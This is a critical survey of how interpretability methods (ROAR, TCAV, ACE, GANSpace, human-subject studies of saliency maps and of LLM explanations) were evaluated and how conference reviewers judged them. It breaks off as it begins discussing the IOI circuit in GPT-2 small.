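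One remedy is to ignore the signs and remove the pixels with the largest scores in either direction. Hooker and colleagues had in effect tried this in 2018 by squaring the scores, which ranks the pixels in the same order. Squaring made the three basic methods perform slightly better than random, which fits Cai and colleagues' explanation. But they still did far worse than SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, so the signs can't fully explain the results.

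Cai and colleagues mainly propose reversing the test by keeping the top-ranked pixels, removing the rest and retraining. A good map should then preserve accuracy. When they kept 10% of the pixels, Integrated Gradients consistently came first among the three methods they compared. Under ROAR, it had come first on one dataset and last on another. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels, but dismissed the test because all the methods scored about the same. The two groups therefore disagree about which version of the test can distinguish between methods. Cai and colleagues also reduced the computation the test needs by adjusting only the last layer of the original network instead of training a new one. This keeps the test closer to the network that the map is supposed to explain, which was Reviewer 2's concern in 2019.

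Their case for the new ranking rests partly on theory. They expected Integrated Gradients to rank first because it compares the input with an explicit baseline, and they count its doing so as evidence for the new metric. On a larger Transformer network, though, Integrated Gradients did barely better than random. They blame the method for this, pointing out that for $f(x) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at (1, 1), it gives both features zero credit when it starts from (0, 0), because the two slopes are zero all along the path. They may well be right about that failure, but since they blamed the method when the result contradicted the theory, it is hard to see what result would have counted against the metric.

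## Papers whose main evidence was pictures, 2019 and 2020

In 2019 and 2020, NeurIPS accepted two papers that readers judged largely by eye, even as researchers were proposing metrics to make such judgments of explanations unnecessary. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which displays the parts of photographs that matter to an image classifier. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) presented sliders that change the pictures an image generator makes. The ACE paper also reported experiments with people and tests on the network, while *GANSpace* offered little evidence besides images.

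### What a concept activation vector measures

A saliency map can highlight a zebra's flank without showing whether the stripes or the colour mattered. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a method called TCAV that lets a user ask about stripes directly:

1. Collect some pictures of striped things and some random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
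3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped side.
4. For each zebra photograph $x$, compute how the network's zebra score changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of activations and $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns them into the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive.

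Suppose the layer has two units and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). If the slopes of the zebra score for one photograph are 2 and −1, then $S$ is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and the photograph counts as positive. If 80 of 100 photographs count as positive, the TCAV score is 0.8. The size of $S$ doesn't affect the TCAV score, so a concept that raises the zebra score very slightly in every photograph gets 1, while one that raises it a lot in 60% of them and lowers it slightly in the rest gets 0.6.

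Any set of pictures produces a vector, so the vector may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The TCAV paper also reports a test with approximate ground truth. The researchers printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a network could learn to use the caption, the object or both. They trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions, then measured how well each did on photographs without captions. A network that had relied on the captions should do badly. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people tried to work out from saliency maps whether the caption or the object mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICML published the paper in 2018,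 so it has no official public reviews.

### How ACE finds its concepts

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thought of and collected examples for. ACE searches for concepts automatically. It takes 50 training photographs of one class, such as police vans, and divides each into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It divides each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 patches, because large patches tend to capture objects and small ones tend to capture textures. This gives about 7,250 patches per class.

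ACE then resizes every patch to the network's input size, runs it through the network and sorts the patches into 25 clusters by their activations. It keeps the 40 patches nearest the centre of each cluster and drops clusters that come from one or a few photographs. ACE treats each remaining cluster as a concept and computes its TCAV score, but a person has to look at the patches and decide what they show, for example tyres.

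Ghorbani and colleagues cite Dabkowski and Gal in support of the resizing, although one of Dabkowski and Gal's reviewers had objected to that step in 2017. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best with classifiers that can handle changes in scale and proportions.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo were important, but the asphalt was not. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. They looked through 50 of the basketball training photographs and found a jersey in 48.

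### The numbers behind the pictures

In the first human experiment, 30 people looked at sets of six images and picked the one that didn't belong. They got 99% right for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. In the second, 30 people chose between four patches from one concept and four random patches from the same class. They chose the concept's patches 95.6% of the time. They also described the concept in one word, and on average 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. The two most common words covered 77% of the answers.

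These experiments show that the patches in a cluster look alike to people and usually suggest a similar word. This is something of an achievement for an automatic method, but ACE had already removed the patches that didn't resemble the rest. The participants also didn't have to judge how the network classifies images, so the experiments only test plausibility.

The other tests did involve the network. On 1,000 new photographs, removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of those it had classified correctly. Showing it only those five concepts restored roughly 80% of its original accuracy. The removal test is a deletion metric without retraining, so Hooker and colleagues' objection about unfamiliar images applies. Ghorbani and colleagues also removed concepts in random order, which is a helpful comparison because those photographs look unfamiliar too.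 But they matched the number of concepts removed, not the number of pixels, and removing a concept that covers half the picture will do more damage than removing one in the corner.

The best test of ACE was to paste patches from a class's four most important concepts in random positions on a blank image, making 100 such images per class. The network classified more than 80% of the images correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. (Guessing would give 0.1%, not the 0.001% that the paper prints.) Scattered bits of zebra skin were enough for the network to classify an image as a zebra. The test measures the network's behavior, so its result doesn't depend on what people find convincing. It also showed that ACE's top concepts often weren't enough for a correct classification. Readers couldn't learn this from the appendix, which includes only stitched images that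 the network classified correctly.

### What ACE's reviewers asked

In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Reviewer 2 praised the evaluation as thorough and listed the odd-one-out task and the removal tests among its "appropriate methodologies". Reviewer 1 found the user study convincing but wanted more quantification, asking how similar different people's descriptions were and what the 77% meant.

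The authors replied that two participants gave the same answer to 5.8 of the 15 questions on average, or 39%. This is consistent with the other figures, because if 56% of people choose one word and 21% another, two people picked at random will match about 36% of the time. The revised paper leaves out the 39% figure, which sounds much less impressive than 77%.

Reviewer 3 liked the idea and the use of human subjects, but found the description of the experiments very hard to follow. The reviewer's harshest words were for the desiderata, the three properties that the authors thought a concept should have:

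- Meaningfulness. An example of the concept means something by itself, and different people give it similar meanings.
- Coherency. Examples of the concept look like each other and unlike examples of other concepts.
- Importance. The network needs the concept to be present to recognise the class correctly.

Reviewer 3 called the desiderata for ACE's concepts "ill-defined, inconsistent, and overall vacuous". The paper defined neither "concept" nor "meaning", and the reviewer pointed out that cars are surely a meaningful concept even though they can look very different. Reviewer 1 had found the same section nice and concise. The NeurIPS meta-review partly agreed with Reviewer 3, calling the desiderata "somewhat vague", but repeated that the work was thoroughly evaluated. Those two remarks are in some tension, because the human experiments were supposed to show that ACE's concepts meet the desiderata.

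No reviewer points out that the third property, importance, doesn't match what ACE measures. The authors define a concept as important if the network needs it to make the right prediction, but a TCAV score reflects what happens when the concept becomes slightly stronger. If the network is already certain that it sees a zebra, more stripes may change nothing, even though it would fail to recognize the zebra without any. The plain gradient has the same weakness. The removal test is closer to the authors' definition.

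Reviewer 3 also objected to the "very bad message" that automatic concepts would remove the need for human intervention, because if ACE extracts garbage, nobody can use it to debug the model. The authors agreed to delete the sentence with that message. They also promised to move the desiderata to the discussion at the end, but the revised paper still has them near the beginning, with a disclaimer that the list may be incomplete.

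The same reviewer twice singled out the figure with the stitched images, asked for it to be more prominent and was sure it would "garner a lot of attention". That figure illustrates the paper's best test, and it is unclear from the review whether the reviewer was impressed by the test or just by the images.

### How reliable the concepts turned out to be

Reviewer 1 asked why the paper used TCAV to score the concepts, and the authors replied that it was simple and suited their goal. Nobody asked whether TCAV would give the same score twice, and later research suggests that it may not.

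Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied the effect of the random pictures. They warned that the same concept may score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, so a user could conclude either that it matters or that it doesn't. They proved that the variance of the vector shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The TCAV score may stay unstable even when the vector is stable, because it counts only the signs of $S(x)$. If $S(x)$ is about zero for many photographs, a tiny change in the vector can flip their signs. Averaging over several runs, as Kim and colleagues had recommended, reduces the problem.

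A concept's vector also depends on which pictures are used to compute it. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) computed vectors for 32 concepts in one scene classifier, using two collections of labelled photographs. Vectors from both collections detected their concepts well. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The two "ceiling" vectors had a similarity of 0.267. ACE avoids part of this problem by taking its examples from photographs of the class it explains, though it still needs other pictures to compare them with.

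A vector can also encode more than its label suggests. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, showed this partly with artificial images in which they controlled how concepts and classes were related. A vector labelled "striped" may also encode "red", in which case its TCAV score mixes the effects of both. They also found that vectors for the same concept are inconsistent across layers and can depend on where the concept appears in the image. *ICON decomposition* (2026) likewise lists instability and the influence of correlated concepts as the two main problems with such scores. ACE's basketball result may be affected, because jerseys appear with players and a court, which could account for some of the "jersey" vector's high score.

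Nicolson and colleagues still support using concept vectors, but recommend computing them at several layers and checking how related concepts overlap. This seems reasonable for a user with a specific question. Both steps are harder to do for ACE, which produces up to 25 unnamed concepts per class.

Researchers with newer methods have criticised ACE's patches too. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) write that ACE's generic segments can combine different features. *FACE* (2025) compares ACE with three methods that factorise the network's activations, describing them as mixtures of a few recurring patterns and treating each pattern as a concept. ACE did substantially worse than all three. The test added and deleted concepts, and the method that *FACE* introduces did best, so this is weaker evidence than the studies of the vectors.

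### From principal components to sliders

GANSpace is about generators, which turn lists of random numbers into images. StyleGAN2, one of the models in the paper, first converts the random numbers into another list $w$ of 512 numbers, then feeds $w$ into every layer of the generator. Nobody decided what any of the 512 numbers should do.

Härkönen and colleagues looked for useful directions with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions in which data vary most. If the data were people's heights and arm lengths, the first direction would be overall size, because the two rise together, and the second would be how long someone's arms are for their height. The researchers sampled a million lists $w$ and computed their 512 principal directions. To edit an image, they add a multiple of one direction $v_k$:

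$$w' = w + x_k v_k$$

The user moves a slider that sets $x_k$, watches how the picture changes and names the slider. BigGAN, another generator, has no $w$, so the researchers applied PCA to the activations of an early layer and used linear regression to find the matching change in the random numbers.

Many directions changed several things at once. In a model trained on portraits, one of the first directions rotated the head and also changed the person's apparent gender. The researchers could often separate such effects by changing $w$ only for some layers. When they applied this direction to the first three layers alone, it rotated the head with little other change. Another direction, applied to two later layers, changed the hair colour.

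Pictures are better evidence that a slider rotates heads in generated images than that a saliency map is right. A saliency map is supposed to show something hidden inside the network, and Adebayo and colleagues had found that some maps look a lot like the output of an edge detector. The slider claim is about the generator's output, so anyone can check it by moving the slider and looking. Härkönen and colleagues also printed some failures. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and the wrinkle slider had no significant effect on a child's face.

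They also compared PCA with random directions. When they kept the first eight PCA values of a cat picture fixed and randomised the other 504, the pose stayed the same and the cat's appearance changed. When they kept eight random directions fixed instead, almost everything changed. Part of this difference is expected, because PCA puts the directions with the most variation first, while eight random directions out of 512 account for about 1.6% of the variation on average. It is more interesting that the first eight directions mostly control pose and leave appearance alone, which PCA doesn't guarantee.

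### A rejection and an acceptance

Aaron Hertzmann, a co-author of the paper, writes in *Quantitative Evaluation Isn't Everything* that ECCV, a computer vision conference, rejected it in 2020, largely because it lacked quantitative evaluation. He says the reviewers didn't specify which evaluation would be useful, what the method should be compared with, or what question needed an answer. They just seemed to believe that every paper must have numbers. He adds that no relevant baseline existed at the time, and that the NeurIPS reviewers were "more receptive".

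NeurIPS accepted *GANSpace* (2020), but in the published reviews, Reviewers 1 and 2 both said the results were mostly qualitative, and Reviewer 4 complained after the rebuttal about the "overall lack of strong quantitative evaluation". Only Reviewer 3 did not share this concern, writing that "ultimately images look very convincing".

Reviewer 1, who gave the paper a 4 and recommended rejection, also did what the ECCV reviewers reportedly hadn't. The review asked whether the sliders worked because of PCA or because of the restriction to certain layers. The paper's comparisons leave this open:

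| | Applied to all layers | Applied to chosen layers |
|---|---|---|
| PCA directions | Often mix several changes | Often give clean controls |
| Random directions | Mix pose and appearance | Not shown |

Reviewer 1 suggested applying random directions to chosen layers, or simply changing one of the 512 numbers at a time, as a baseline. Neither test required anyone else's method. The comparison was relevant because PCA would be unnecessary if random directions also gave clean controls.

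The authors replied that in their experiments, changes to single numbers had been no more interpretable than random directions, which were "sometimes somewhat interpretable". They didn't say what happened when they restricted either to chosen layers. Reviewer 1 kept the score at 4. Reviewer 2 was concerned that the authors hadn't answered clearly, but kept a favourable rating. Reviewer 4 called Reviewer 1's case strong and was no longer convinced that the PCA directions were meaningful, but still leaned towards acceptance because the layer-wise editing was interesting in itself.

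The NeurIPS meta-reviewer acknowledged the doubts about PCA but called the directions reasonable and said they "work in practice". The meta-reviewer asked the authors only to add the related papers reviewers had mentioned. The authors did so, but the published paper still lacks the comparison.

This is the clearest example so far of a paper being accepted because of its pictures despite an objection. Three of the four reviewers ended up agreeing that an important control was missing, and the conference accepted the paper without it. In the committee's defence, the sliders do change the images, and an artist who wants to turn a head doesn't need to know whether PCA was essential. The missing control matters more if the paper is supposed to explain how the generator organises what it has learned.

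### What a table of numbers would have added

Hertzmann credits benchmarks with much of the progress in computer vision, because earlier papers typically showed results on their own data or on the same few images, which made it hard to tell which methods were better. But he complains that reviewers look for a table in which the new method wins, without asking whether its numbers mean anything. CVPR, another vision conference, rejected a paper of his on estimating human motion at least partly because its benchmark scores were no better than those of earlier methods. He says that the motions looked much more realistic, and that the benchmark's supposed ground truth contained measurement errors of the kind his method was designed to fix.

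He also thinks reviewers sometimes request a user study to avoid a hard decision, when no study would change their minds. He prefers a rule of thumb he heard from Maneesh Agrawala, that an evaluation should be designed to answer a question. ACE's odd-one-out experiment does poorly by this rule. An algorithm had already selected the patches for similarity, so it was fairly predictable that people would find them similar, even though the 99% result looks rigorous.

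Hertzmann's argument is weaker when the authors choose which images to print. With 512 directions and 18 layers in the portrait model, there are 87,552 ways to combine one direction with an unbroken run of layers. The paper shows a few dozen, and the authors could have found that many even if most combinations did nothing useful. Reviewer 4 asked how many directions they had gone through before finding the one they called "glasses", and suspected that the process was "manual, subjective, and tedious". The authors answered that they already knew many of the directions, and that finding each of the others had taken at most five minutes. This eases the concern about effort but leaves out how often a slider fails. If the glasses slider worked on only 30% of faces, trying it on 20 faces would still produce about six good examples.

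More pictures could have solved some of these problems. The supplement shows the first 20 PCA directions for several models in order, next to 20 random ones, so the authors couldn't pick their favourites there. They could have done the same with the chosen layers, which would have answered Reviewer 1 without any numbers. But measuring how often a slider works requires applying it to many randomly chosen faces and counting the successes. When Reviewer 2 asked how to compare such methods, the authors suggested using computer-generated images with known attributes. The direction of the head is known in a rendered face, for example, so these images would have provided ground truth for at least some of the sliders. The published paper doesn't include such a test.

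## How reviewers judged studies with human subjects, 2018 to 2020

Researchers can have people evaluate explanations by asking which of two they prefer, or by giving them a task and measuring whether an explanation helps. Many tasks have right answers, unlike preferences. For example, if people have to predict a model's output, the researcher can run the model and check. ACE's odd-one-out task also had right answers, but they came from ACE's own clusters. In 2018, NeurIPS accepted a paper that timed people on a task and used the results to choose the model itself. In 2020, it accepted one study that asked people for their preferences and another that had them assess faulty models.

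### Timing people as they follow a decision tree

Researchers often make a model interpretable by optimising a proxy, a quantity that a computer can calculate, such as the number of features the model uses. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, replaced the proxy with measurements of people. They looked for the model $M$ with the highest value of

$$p(X \mid M)\,p(M)$$

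where $p(X \mid M)$ is high if the model is accurate on the data $X$, and $p(M)$, the "prior" of the title, is high if people can follow the model easily. Doshi-Velez and Kim both co-wrote the paper, which took its task from their 2017 framework. Participants saw a decision tree, a flow chart of questions that ends in an answer, and a list of feature values, and had to work out the tree's answer. The score for an input $x$ was

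$$\mathrm{HIS}(x, M) = \max\bigl(0,\; T_{\max} - \bar{T}(x, M)\bigr)$$

where $\bar{T}$ is people's average response time and $T_{\max}$ is a cap. With a cap of 60 seconds, a tree that takes people 20 seconds scores 40.

Timing people on every possible tree would cost too much, so the method searches:

1. Train 500 varied trees that all reach a set accuracy.
2. Time people on one of them.
3. Estimate the response times of the untested trees, assuming that trees which rely on similar features take similar times.
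4. Test the tree that could plausibly be the fastest, given the uncertainty in the estimates, and repeat.

Lage and colleagues first compared four common proxies for interpretability: the number of nodes in the tree, the average number of steps to an answer, the average number of different features used along the way, and the number of features in the whole tree. The best tree by one proxy sometimes ranked low by another. For example, a tree can use only two features and still be long if it splits on them repeatedly at different thresholds. In simulations where one proxy was treated as the true measure, measuring the right proxy on a few inputs could work better than measuring the wrong one accurately. This second result supports running small human studies, although both results came from calculations without human subjects.

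The human evidence was much thinner. Seven machine learning students and postdocs answered questions about trees that predict people's incomes, and nine about trees that identify poisonous mushrooms. Response times fell over ten rounds. The search settled on trees with few features for incomes and trees with few nodes and short paths for mushrooms. This suggests that the best proxy depends on the data, although the differences were not statistically significant, according to the appendix. An earlier pilot on Mechanical Turk had gone worse. It compared response times for two trees, with 33 and 24 responses. The first tree had a higher mean time (31.6 seconds against 30.9) but a lower median (26.9 against 30.3).

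### Credit for asking people at all

In the published reviews of a 2018 NIPS paper on choosing models with human help, Reviewer 3 wrote that interpretability research often equates interpretability with some mathematical property and optimises it "without actually running any studies with actual humans". The reviewer thought the paper filled a "much-needed gap", but noted that none of the models chosen with human help beat those chosen by a simple proxy. The reviewer also wrote that the results varied too much to support firm conclusions, and asked for a measure of statistical significance. Still, the reviewer found it hard to criticise the paper too much for weak results on such a challenging task. Reviewer 2 counted the large variance as valuable information because it might affect any method that relies on people.

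After the authors' reply, Reviewer 3 suggested a more direct experiment in which people would be given models with different proxy scores and asked which ones they found interpretable. This would have tested the proxies without a search algorithm. The reviewer had also asked whether the response time takes correctness into account. The formula doesn't, so a tree that people misread quickly would still get an excellent score. Participants were right more than 85% of the time, which limits the effect of this flaw on the study.

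Two reviewers doubted the part of the method meant for neural networks. Since nobody can follow a network by hand, the method fits a small decision tree to the network's behaviour near one input and measures how long people take to use the tree. Reviewer 1 wasn't convinced that an interpretable stand-in makes the network interpretable. Reviewer 3 called this the least convincing part of the paper and noted that it seemed to have no results from human subjects. Faithfulness is an issue only in this part, because people who correctly follow an ordinary decision tree have understood the model itself. A stand-in tree can be quick to read and still misdescribe the network, and the method required it to match only 90% of the network's answers on nearby inputs.

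### Three classes of bug

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked whether attribution methods help people find out that something is wrong with a model. They sorted bugs into three classes:

- Data contamination, when the training data are faulty. They tested misleading backgrounds and wrong labels.
- Model contamination, when something corrupts the network itself. They tested weights that had been accidentally reset.
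- Test-time contamination, when the network receives inputs unlike its training data.

For the misleading backgrounds, they trained a network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. The network still gave the associated answer 97% of the time when shown the backgrounds without animals, so they had good reason to expect a correct map to highlight the background. They report that the maps did. The maps helped less with wrong labels, because a mislabelled training photograph got much the same map from a network trained with the wrong label as from one trained with the right label.

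The evidence on backgrounds is weaker than it looks. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with two answer keys using SSIM, the image-similarity measure from the randomisation tests. The first key marks the whole background and nothing else. The second weights that key by the same method's own map of the empty background, so each method is scored partly against its own output. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had done best under ROAR, scored 0.06 and 0.08 against the first key but 0.89 and 0.98 against the second. They describe the evidence from the two keys as similar.

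### Fifty-four quality testers

For their human study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at photographs of dogs, each shown with the breed the model had predicted and a saliency map. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell, and gave a reason. The study covered a normal model and four faulty ones, each with maps from three methods.

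Participants clearly rejected three of the faulty models, mostly citing the wrong predictions. They were less sure about the model trained on misleading backgrounds, in which every beagle stood in a canyon and every Great Pyrenees in snow. The average ratings were:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Misleading backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

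Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people "fail to identify defective models using attributions" and rely primarily on the model's predictions. Participants did report this, but testers could spot three of the bugs from the wrong predictions alone, without the attribution maps. One model had learned from completely random labels, a far cruder fault than the 10% of wrong labels in the computer experiment. Another had a reset final layer. In the third case, the dogs belonged to breeds the model had never learned, so every answer was wrong.

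The misleading backgrounds are the most important test, because the model could name the breeds correctly for the wrong reason. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants rated the faulty model 1.5 to 1.8 points lower on average than the normal one, and most said the map had not highlighted what they expected. Those maps apparently helped some people, though others still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, participants rated the faulty model slightly above the normal one. The paper reports no ratings from people who saw the predictions without maps, so its results don't show how much any of the maps contributed.

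### A result that one reviewer already knew

In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Reviewer 2 wrote that many interpretability papers give debugging as a motivation, but that most never test for it and "settled for nice looking visualizations". This paper did test for it, but Reviewer 2 was the least impressed of its reviewers and had "a hard time figuring out what new value this paper provides". The reviewer objected that people's tendency to follow the prediction and ignore the explanation was already known from research on human-computer interaction, and cited a 2019 study by Lai and Tan on detecting deception.

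Reviewer 2 also considered the user study not quite thorough. For instance, it didn't properly discuss whether participants knew what the training images looked like. This could easily have changed the result, since a participant who knew that every training beagle stood in a canyon would have understood why the canyon was highlighted.

Reviewer 1 found a more basic problem with the main conclusion. Participants could apparently pick only one reason for each rating. A wrong label is more obvious than an odd map, so someone who noticed both would probably pick the label. The reviewer suggested allowing several reasons, or asking only about images the model had classified correctly. Either change would have been easy and would have tested the maps more fairly. Reviewer 1 was otherwise satisfied and kept the score at 7.

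Reviewer 3 liked the user study and the range of methods, but thought the authors had sometimes used the methods wrongly. The reviewer argued that to find out why a model misclassifies something, one should explain its loss (the measure of its error), not its output. Reviewer 4 called the experiments well designed and their insights interesting, but complained of a "lack of deeper technical insights".

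The NeurIPS meta-review praised the "really strong empirical results (and user study)" and asked for more precise characterisation and theoretical analysis. The part of the study most in doubt was whether testers were using the attribution maps, and theoretical analysis of the maps would not have resolved this. The meta-review covered Reviewer 1's suggestions only with a general request to incorporate the feedback. The published paper remains empirical, but it cites Lai and Tan and adds a small test of influence functions, a technique Reviewer 1 had brought up for finding the training examples behind a prediction.

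### Asking 455 people what they prefer

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked people on Mechanical Turk only which of two explanations of a model's prediction was better. Participants also saw the prediction and the input. The inputs were small photographs, tweets, spoken words and heartbeat recordings. After discarding people who answered too fast or failed too many check questions, the researchers had 4,970 choices from 455 participants.

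Five of the six methods highlighted parts of the input. They included LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM++ (a variant of GradCAM) and Anchor, which looks for a part of the input that is enough to fix the prediction. The sixth, explanation by example, showed the training examples whose activations in the network's last convolutional layer were most similar to those of the input. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won:

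| | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation by example | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8 | – | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
| Saliency maps | 39.4 | – | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Anchor | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |

Jeyakumar and colleagues warned that the winning methods were not inherently better, only the most appealing to people without machine learning knowledge. They also described how an accurate explanation can lose in a preference study. As with Dabkowski and Gal's polar bears, a faithful map may highlight the background, such as the sky around an aeroplane. People expect it to highlight the plane, so they choose another explanation. Explanation by example avoids this problem because it shows more photographs of planes without indicating which part of them mattered. The researchers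 called the problem an "ironic downside" of highlighting methods, but it is a stronger argument against asking for preferences than against those methods.

### An ill-posed question becomes an ill-posed problem

Reviewer 3 gave the most detailed criticism in NeurIPS's published reviews of *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020). The reviewer wrote that asking average users which explanation they prefer is "an ill-posed question" when the data take some expertise to understand. The reviewer argued that someone who can't read a heartbeat trace can't tell whether a highlighted part matters, and will naturally prefer to see similar traces. Even for photographs, the reviewer thought the study would show only which explanations people agree with most, not how good the explanations are.

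Reviewer 3 also proposed a better experiment. Participants would see an explanation and guess whether the model had classified the input correctly, and a control group would guess without one. The difference in accuracy would measure how much each explanation helps. After the rebuttal, the reviewer kept the original score because the concerns "can only be answered by redesign", and called the paper's takeaways "possibly misleading".

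Reviewer 4 asked what "better" meant and thought the study was not very useful for making decisions in any real application. Reviewer 2 doubted that laypeople should be judging explanations of heart arrhythmias, and suspected that the choice of colours or image resolution could have changed the ranking. But because there was no agreed way to evaluate explanations, Reviewer 2 saw the study as a step in a complementary direction and kept a rating of borderline accept.

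The NeurIPS meta-review recommended acceptance. It reported that one reviewer considered the paper a good first step which "does not address the fact evaluating explanations is an ill-posed problem", while three still found it interesting enough. Reviewer 3 had actually made a narrower objection, that one question was put to the wrong people, and had suggested a remedy. The meta-review presented this as a problem for the whole field, which no single paper could be expected to solve, and that made the objection much easier to set aside.

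The reviewers of the two 2020 papers treated preference and performance differently. Two reviewers of the preference study thought its question was the wrong one to ask. Reviewers of the study by Adebayo and colleagues criticized its novelty, theory and design details, but none said its question to participants was meaningless. NeurIPS accepted both papers.

### Nearly a thousand people and four explanations

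In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested explanations much as Reviewer 3 had wanted. They ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, 950 people in all, on four methods for explaining image classifiers: GradCAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet builds its predictions from small regions of an image, and its heat maps show the evidence in each region. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of an image with patches from training photographs.

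In HIVE's agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. With GradCAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They may be right, but they compared the results with random guessing rather than with people who saw no explanation, so some participants may have been inclined to say yes even without one.

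The distinction task removes that inclination by showing explanations for four possible answers and asking which answer is correct. The researchers hid the names of the classes so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. A second question, asked for GradCAM and BagNet, was which answer the model had given. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. For GradCAM on birds, the results were:

| | Found the correct answer | Found the model's answer |
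|---|---|---|
| Model was right | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Model was wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |

When the model was wrong, people could often tell what it had answered, but they did no better than chance at identifying the correct answer. The maps therefore gave people some information about the model but didn't help them correct it. This doesn't prove the maps unfaithful, because a faithful explanation must also reflect the model's mistakes.

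Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they wanted a model to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would give up explanations for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. HIVE also compared GradCAM's results with three automatic scores for how well a heat map covers the object, and found almost no relation between the scores and people's confidence in the predictions. The studies were cheap, with one of those on GradCAM costing $70, which weakens the argument that human studies are unaffordable.

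### Do preferred explanations help?

Several recent studies measured what people thought of explanations as well as what they could do with them. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared actionable explanations with "placebic" ones, which sound like explanations but contain nothing useful. People were equally satisfied with both, but those given actionable explanations were more accurate and earned higher bonuses. In *HiBRIDGE* (2026), a study of a robot that talks to groups, participants preferred layered explanations of its behaviour to flat ones, but neither kind helped them predict what the robot would do next.

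Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model, but a gain of two percentage points is weak support for that. Their examples are more informative, showing that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the new question and could mislead when it offered a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

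Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high school graduates science and maths problems too hard for most of them, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 saw something different alongside the answers. The first two columns below follow from the accuracy and recall that the paper reports:

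| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. These arguments made people more sceptical of wrong answers, which matters most when accepting a mistake would do serious harm. But the group that saw the full reasoning was just as accurate overall. It accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, so the claim that reasoning persuades people without informing them is too strong. With only about 200 judgements per group, chance could easily produce a gap of six or seven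 points. Participants rated the full reasoning and its summary the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, even though those who saw the full reasoning tied for the most accurate judgements.

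## The review of a circuit in GPT-2 small, 2023

Most of the explanations that reviewers had judged up to 2020 identified which part of an input mattered to a model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to work out which parts of a model do a particular job and how they do it, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability. They described a circuit of 26 components in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. ICLR accepted the paper for its 2023 conference. A researcher who posts online as LawrenceC, and who helped with the rebuttals, later wrote an account of the reviews. He counts the paper as one of the first two in mechanistic interpretability at a top conference.

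### Mary or John

"Mary" is the natural next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, and John is the subject. Wang and colleagues called the task of predicting this name indirect object identification (IOI) and generated sentences for it from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects.

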